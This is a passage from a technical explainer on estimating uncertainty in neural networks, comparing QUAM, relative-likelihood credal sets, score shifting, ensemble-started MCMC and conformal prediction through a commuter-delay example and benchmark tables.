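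The final estimate uses all the networks that the searches pass through, including those from intermediate rounds. Each network gets a weight that falls exponentially with its training loss divided by a temperature that the modeller chooses. Unlike correct importance weights, these weights don't account for how readily the search finds each kind of network, so the estimate can include the missing prediction but give it the wrong probability. In the example above, a set with one network from each group and equal losses would give an estimate of 0.5 × 0.55 ≈ 0.28 instead of 0.17.

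The largest tests used ImageNet photographs and EfficientNet classifiers. The next table gives their separation scores. Each of the first two tasks is to separate ordinary photographs from a collection that researchers chose because classifiers confidently mislabel its images. The third is to separate the reference network's mistakes from its correct answers.

| Task | Reference network's own entropy | MC Dropout | Deep Ensemble | Ensemble of last layers | QUAM |
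|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar objects (ImageNet-O) | 0.626 | 0.680 | 0.709 | 0.562 | 0.753 |
| Misleading photographs (ImageNet-A) | 0.792 | 0.827 | 0.874 | 0.686 | 0.872 |
| Reference network's mistakes | 0.867 | 0.796 | 0.780 | 0.657 | 0.904 |

QUAM changed only the last layer of the reference network, so the closest comparison is the ensemble of retrained last layers. That ensemble scored much lower, which suggests that a deliberate search finds disagreement that changing the seed does not. The full Deep Ensemble combined existing networks of several sizes and did about as well as QUAM on the misleading photographs. These scores measure only ranking, so the best evidence that QUAM's uncertainty estimates are the right size still comes from the small two-crescents problem, where they were close to HMC's.

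### Admitting every network above a threshold

Löhr, Mohr and colleagues (2025), in *Credal Prediction based on Relative Likelihood*, avoid weights altogether. They define a network's relative likelihood as

R(θ) = p(D|θ) / (highest likelihood of any network)

and admit every network with R(θ) ≥ α, where the modeller sets α between 0 and 1. The prediction for each class is then a range, from the lowest to the highest probability that any admitted network gives it. The term for such a set of probability distributions is a credal set. As *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) notes, it shrinks from all possible distributions when α is close to 0 to only the best-fitting network's prediction when α = 1.

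The exact version of a DeepLR interval is a range of this kind. It includes a value c if some network that predicts c has a log-likelihood within 1.92 of the maximum, which means R(θ) ≥ e^(−1.92) = 0.147.

The three members in the likelihood-weighting example had relative likelihoods of 1, 0.368 and 0.0067, and they predicted 2, 3 and 8. A relative-likelihood threshold of 0.1 admits the first two members and gives a range from 2 to 3. A threshold of 0.005 admits all three and extends the range to 8. The third member had almost no effect on the likelihood-weighted average, which was 2.30.

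A range doesn't depend on how often training reaches each basin. If some admitted networks predict 30 minutes and others 45, the range includes both values whether training ends in the two basins in a 90/10 or a 70/30 split. But the range also leaves out each basin's posterior probability. On the commuter's new route, where networks in one basin predict no delay and those in the other predict 10 minutes, the probability of a long delay ranges from about 0 to about 1. The range would be the same if the second basin held 1% of the posterior instead of 30%. A weighted average would fall from 0.30 to 0.01, which matters to someone deciding when to leave home.

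The choice of α determines the width of the range. Löhr and colleagues illustrate this with ten draws from a 50/50 process, six of which come out as 1. The best-fitting probability is 0.6, and the true value of 0.5 has a relative likelihood of 0.82. Setting α to 0.9 therefore excludes the true value, while setting it to 0.8 includes it.

Löhr and colleagues use 20 trained networks to approximate the set of all networks with relative likelihood above a threshold α, which is impossible to list in full. They train one network to fit as well as possible, then stop training each of the others at a different relative likelihood, evenly spaced between α and 1. To make the networks differ, they begin each run with a large constant added to the score of one class, so that the untrained network gives that class a probability close to 1. The ensemble's predicted probabilities therefore initially range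 from about 0 to 1, and training narrows these ranges.

They tested the ranges against human annotators' answers, about 50 per image for small photographs and 100 per example for pairs of sentences. Coverage is stricter here than in the earlier sections because, for every class, the share of annotators who chose it has to fall inside the range for that class. Lowering α raised coverage and widened the ranges. On the sentence pairs, the method reached high levels of coverage that an ordinary ensemble did not. On the photographs, taking the lowest and highest probabilities from an ordinary ensemble gave nearly as good a compromise between coverage and width.

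Wider ranges were worse at identifying unfamiliar images. With α = 1, the separation score for house numbers was 0.948, compared with 0.957 for the ordinary ensemble's ranges. Lowering α reduced the score to 0.906 at α = 0.8 and 0.582 at α = 0.2. A low α admits poorly fitting networks, which disagree about familiar images too.

This training method doesn't search for the highest or lowest prediction at a particular input, so 20 networks may miss the ends of the true range. Löhr and colleagues leave open how many networks would be enough. Early stopping and the biased starting scores can also widen the ranges for reasons unrelated to the amount of data at that input.

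### Shifting the scores of a single network

*Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration* (Hofman, Löhr and colleagues, 2026) applies the same threshold to one trained classifier without retraining it. Before a classifier outputs probabilities, it calculates a score for each class. The method adds a constant t to the score of one class for all inputs, and finds the largest and smallest t that keep the relative likelihood above α. The log-likelihood is a concave function of t, so the permitted values form an interval whose ends are easy to calculate. The class's probabilities at those two ends give the range for that class.

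Suppose a network gives each of 100 logged rides a 30% chance of being late, and 30 were late. With α = 0.147, the shifted probability can range from 22% to 39%.

This procedure can't find a basin that training missed. It applies the same shift to every input, so inputs with the same predicted probabilities get the same ranges. If the network also predicts a 30% chance of lateness on the new route, the range is again 22% to 39%, even though the commuter has never taken that route.

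Hofman and colleagues nevertheless found that, on small photographs, shifting scores balanced coverage and width better than Löhr and colleagues' ensembles when coverage was high. Ensemble-based methods were slightly better at identifying unfamiliar images. The main advantage of shifting scores is that it works with large pretrained models. They applied it to CLIP, which matches images with text, and to TabPFN, which makes predictions from tables of data.

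### Starting MCMC from trained networks

Each member of a Deep Ensemble is a single point in its basin. *Connecting the Dots* (Sommer, Wimmer and colleagues, 2024) adds the surrounding networks by starting one MCMC chain from each trained member. These starting points also help the sampler, because chains that start from random draws from the prior often get stuck in regions where networks fit the data very poorly. The prediction is an equal-weight average over the sampled networks, with the same number taken from each chain.

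Within a basin, a chain that runs long enough visits networks in proportion to their posterior density, so weighting those networks equally is correct. But each of the K chains has a total weight of 1/K, so if the chains never leave their basins, a basin's weight is still the share of training runs that ended in it.

In the two-basin example, with a standard deviation of 3 minutes within each basin, sampling changes the spread as follows:

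| Where the chains start | Spread of the trained networks (minutes) | Spread after sampling (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Basins A and B, in proportions 90/10 | 4.5 | 5.4 |
| Basin A only | 0 | 3.0 |
| Basins A and B, in the correct proportions 70/30 | 6.9 | 7.5 |

Sampling therefore supplies the variation within basins, but it does not correct the proportions between them or add missing ones. Stacking could reweight the chains, but it would not add a basin in which no chain started.

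If chains can cross between basins, their starting points matter less. Sommer and colleagues (2024) plotted pairs of parameters from ten chains in a seven-layer network. The chains stayed in separate clusters in the first layer but overlapped much more in the deeper ones. Sommer and colleagues suggest that only the separate regions in the early layers need their own chains. This would explain why 12 chains gave good predictions even though a small network can have more than 10²⁰⁰ equivalent solutions.

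On a dataset of aerofoil noise, increasing the number of chains and samples also brought intervals from overconfident to nearly the stated coverage. Those chains had a warm-up of 10,000 steps. When chains started from trained networks, a warm-up of 100 steps was enough for test log-likelihood to exceed that of a Deep Ensemble on all six regression datasets. The log-likelihood rose from 0.19 to 0.58 on the aerofoil data and from −1.05 to −0.75 on a protein dataset. These networks had only two hidden layers of 16 units.

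Sommer, Nozadze and colleagues (2025), in *Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles*, replaced the sampler with a faster one. It moves through parameter space at constant energy and omits the usual step that accepts or rejects each move, which introduces a small bias that they control through the step size. Each chain takes 60,000 steps, of which the last 10,000 supply the samples. Their results make it possible to compare sampling within a basin with adding more basins. The table gives test log-likelihood:

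| Data | Parameters | One network | One chain | Deep Ensemble | All chains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures of clothing | 7,452 | −0.725 | −0.684 | −0.486 | −0.430 |
| Pictures of clothing | 61,706 | −0.361 | −0.225 | −0.227 | −0.216 |
| Film reviews | 106,190 | −0.509 | −0.493 | −0.507 | −0.491 |

For the smallest network, several separate solutions helped much more than one chain. For the larger networks, a single chain did at least as well as the whole Deep Ensemble, and more chains added little. This fits Izmailov and colleagues' finding that one HMC chain can capture most of the diversity in predictions. But three comparisons can't establish a trend with network size, and the film-review network also had a different architecture.

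*Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?* (Sommer, Diao and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to networks with millions of parameters by calculating each step from a small batch of records. The noise from these batches pulls the chains away from the posterior. Rescaling the parameters according to how noisy their gradients are reduces this error, but some bias remains. In tests on artificial distributions with several peaks, the sampler could cross between peaks, but these tests don't show how often it crosses between basins of a large network.

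With an 11.2-million-parameter network, the method reached a test log-likelihood of −0.260 on small photographs, compared with −0.303 for a Deep Ensemble, and an accuracy of 91.4%, compared with 90.0%. An older sampler that alternates between large and small steps did equally well. With a 22-million-parameter Vision Transformer on ten classes of ImageNet photographs, test log-likelihood rose from −0.986 to −0.771 while accuracy barely changed, so most of the improvement came from better probabilities. Both versions of the method still average the chains with equal weights.

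### Computing costs

The methods differ most in whether the modeller has to repeat the work for every input:

| Method | Extra computation | Largest networks tested |
|---|---|---|
| DeepLR | Two training runs per input | Small image classifiers with two classes |
| QUAM | One search per class for each input | EfficientNet, last layer only |
| Relative-likelihood ensemble | About 20 training runs, some stopped early | ResNet18 and Vision Transformers |
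| Shifted scores | No training | CLIP and TabPFN |
| MCMC from trained networks | An ensemble, then one chain per member | Vision Transformer, 22 million parameters |

*Quantification of Credal Uncertainty* (2026) tested relative-likelihood sets with a Vision Transformer, using them to decide when a classifier should withhold a prediction.

DeepLR needs less computation than an ensemble if the modeller wants only one interval. For 1,000 inputs, however, it needs 2,000 training runs, while an ensemble can reuse the same five or ten networks for every input. Sluijterman and colleagues suggest using DeepLR for medical or astrophysical predictions where a single estimate justifies the computation.

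QUAM also repeats its search for each input, but restricting the search to the last layer makes this much faster. Evaluating QUAM on both collections of difficult photographs, with all 1,000 ImageNet classes, took less computation than training one more ensemble member. QUAM also did better than MC Dropout when both methods had the same small compute budget and QUAM searched only the most probable classes.

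Sommer and colleagues (2025) estimate that ensemble-started MCMC takes about twice as long in total as a Deep Ensemble. Their timings on six small datasets work out to between two and five times as long, with the highest ratio on the smallest dataset. On the protein data, training took 12 minutes and sampling another 20, while the older sampler took 153 minutes.

### Recalibration and conformal prediction

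A modeller can also correct the ensemble's uncertainty without looking for new networks, by recalibrating its predictions to match held-out data. Temperature scaling does this for classifiers. For regression, the simplest method multiplies every predicted standard deviation by the same factor. The factor that maximises the Gaussian likelihood of the held-out data is the root mean square of the z-scores. If errors are typically twice the predicted standard deviation, every interval doubles in width.

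Conformal prediction chooses the factor so as to guarantee coverage. For 95% intervals with 99 held-out rides, the commuter would:

1. Divide each ride's error by its predicted standard deviation, ignoring the sign.
2. Sort the 99 results and take the 95th smallest.
3. Use the ensemble's mean plus or minus that many standard deviations as the interval for the next ride.

If the next ride comes from the same source as the held-out rides, it is equally likely to take any position in the ranking among them, so it has at least a 95% chance of falling inside its interval, however bad the ensemble is. This method takes almost no computation. Its guarantee is much stronger than any the four likelihood-based approaches offer, because it doesn't require a correct model or posterior.

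But the guarantee applies to the average over inputs. Suppose 3% of rides leave at five in the morning. All the members are in basin A and predict 30 minutes for these rides, with a standard deviation of 2, but the rides actually take about 45. For the remaining rides, the predictive distributions are correct, so the 95% intervals have an average coverage of 92% over all rides. Conformal prediction raises this to 95% by widening every interval by about 18%. The intervals for the five o'clock rides now run from 25.4 to 34.6 minutes and still contain almost none of the actual times.

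Calibrating the five o'clock rides separately would fix their coverage, but only if the commuter has enough held-out rides at that hour. She has none for a route she has never taken. QUAM and DeepLR can still report high uncertainty for that route, because they test which predictions a network could make there while still fitting the existing data.

Even with plenty of held-out rides, an interval can have correct coverage when the ensemble misses a peak. Suppose delays have peaks at 0 and 10 minutes, with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, but the ensemble predicts only the peak at 0. The procedure above would widen the interval to about −10.5 to 10.5 minutes. That interval contains 95% of rides, but half of it covers early arrivals that almost never happen, and it doesn't show the gap between the peaks.

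A conformal method can produce two separate intervals if it ranks outcomes by their predicted density instead of their distance from the mean. This works only if the ensemble's predictive distribution has both peaks. If every member predicts a single Gaussian centred on 0, the density falls with distance from 0, so the method returns the same interval from −10.5 to 10.5.
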